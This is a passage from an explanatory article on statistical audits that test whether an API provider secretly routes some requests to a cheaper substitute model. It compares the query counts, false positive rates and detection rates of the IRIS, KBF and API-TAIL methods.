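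The formula covers missed replacements but not false alarms. It assumes the checker raises an alarm after a single tell, which works only if honest answers almost never contain one. If 5% of honest answers contained a tell, a checker who sampled 72 answers would flag an honest provider 97.5% of the time. To keep the false alarm rate to 5%, tells would have to appear in fewer than about one honest answer in 1,400. Establishing that would take roughly 4,300 honest answers without a tell.

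If the unmodified model also produces tells in 5% of its responses, a checker has to count them rather than treat a single one as proof. When the 4-bit copy answers a tenth of requests, the expected share of tells rises from 5% to 8.7%. Distinguishing these two rates with 95% confidence and a 5% false positive rate takes about 490 queries, nearly seven times the original figure.

A less revealing prompt can make detection impractical. When the researchers asked for a single random number from a range of 100, the 4-bit copy gave a telltale answer only 6% of the time. The formula gives a requirement of 500 queries, but if the original gives such answers 5% of the time, the mixture gives them 5.1% of the time, and detecting that difference would take about 520,000 queries. The 6% rate came from the length and format of the answers, and it fell to zero when the researchers excluded those features.

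These calculations also show why small shares take so many queries to detect. Halving the other model's share doubles the number of queries needed if tells almost never appear in honest answers, and roughly quadruples it if they often do.

The researchers then tried IRIS on 17 commercial models, mixing real answers from two models in known proportions. They used 80 queries per audit and compared the rate of tells with the rate in honest answers. The results cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that a preliminary check had judged distinguishable.

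| Share of requests sent to the other model | Audits that detected it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The average false positive rate was about 2%, but it reached 56% for one pair, probably because the researchers had too few honest answers to estimate the normal rate of tells. KBF also needs the substitute to answer a similarly large share of requests. In Fang and colleagues' simulations with two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate once a cheap substitute answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A substitute of the same class as the original had to answer 22% to 55%.

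*API-TAIL* does better when only a small share of requests goes to the substitute, but it requires a local copy of the approved model. It covers 16 combinations of substitute, approved model and answer length. With 200 requests, 10% of them sent to the substitute, the test detected the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 combinations, and the median detection rate was 99%. With 400 requests, it detected the replacement at least 70% of the time in 14 combinations. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

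The local copy helps because it gives the probability of every token in an answer, including very unlikely ones. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position cut the detection rate for the main substitute from 69% to 8%.

Even so, the test depends on the substitute writing differently from the original model. When 10% of 200 requests go to a substitute, it writes about 20 of the answers, and the threshold for short Qwen answers is eight unusual ones. Most models from other families easily produce that many, but the previous release of the same model often doesn't, so it was the hardest substitute to detect.
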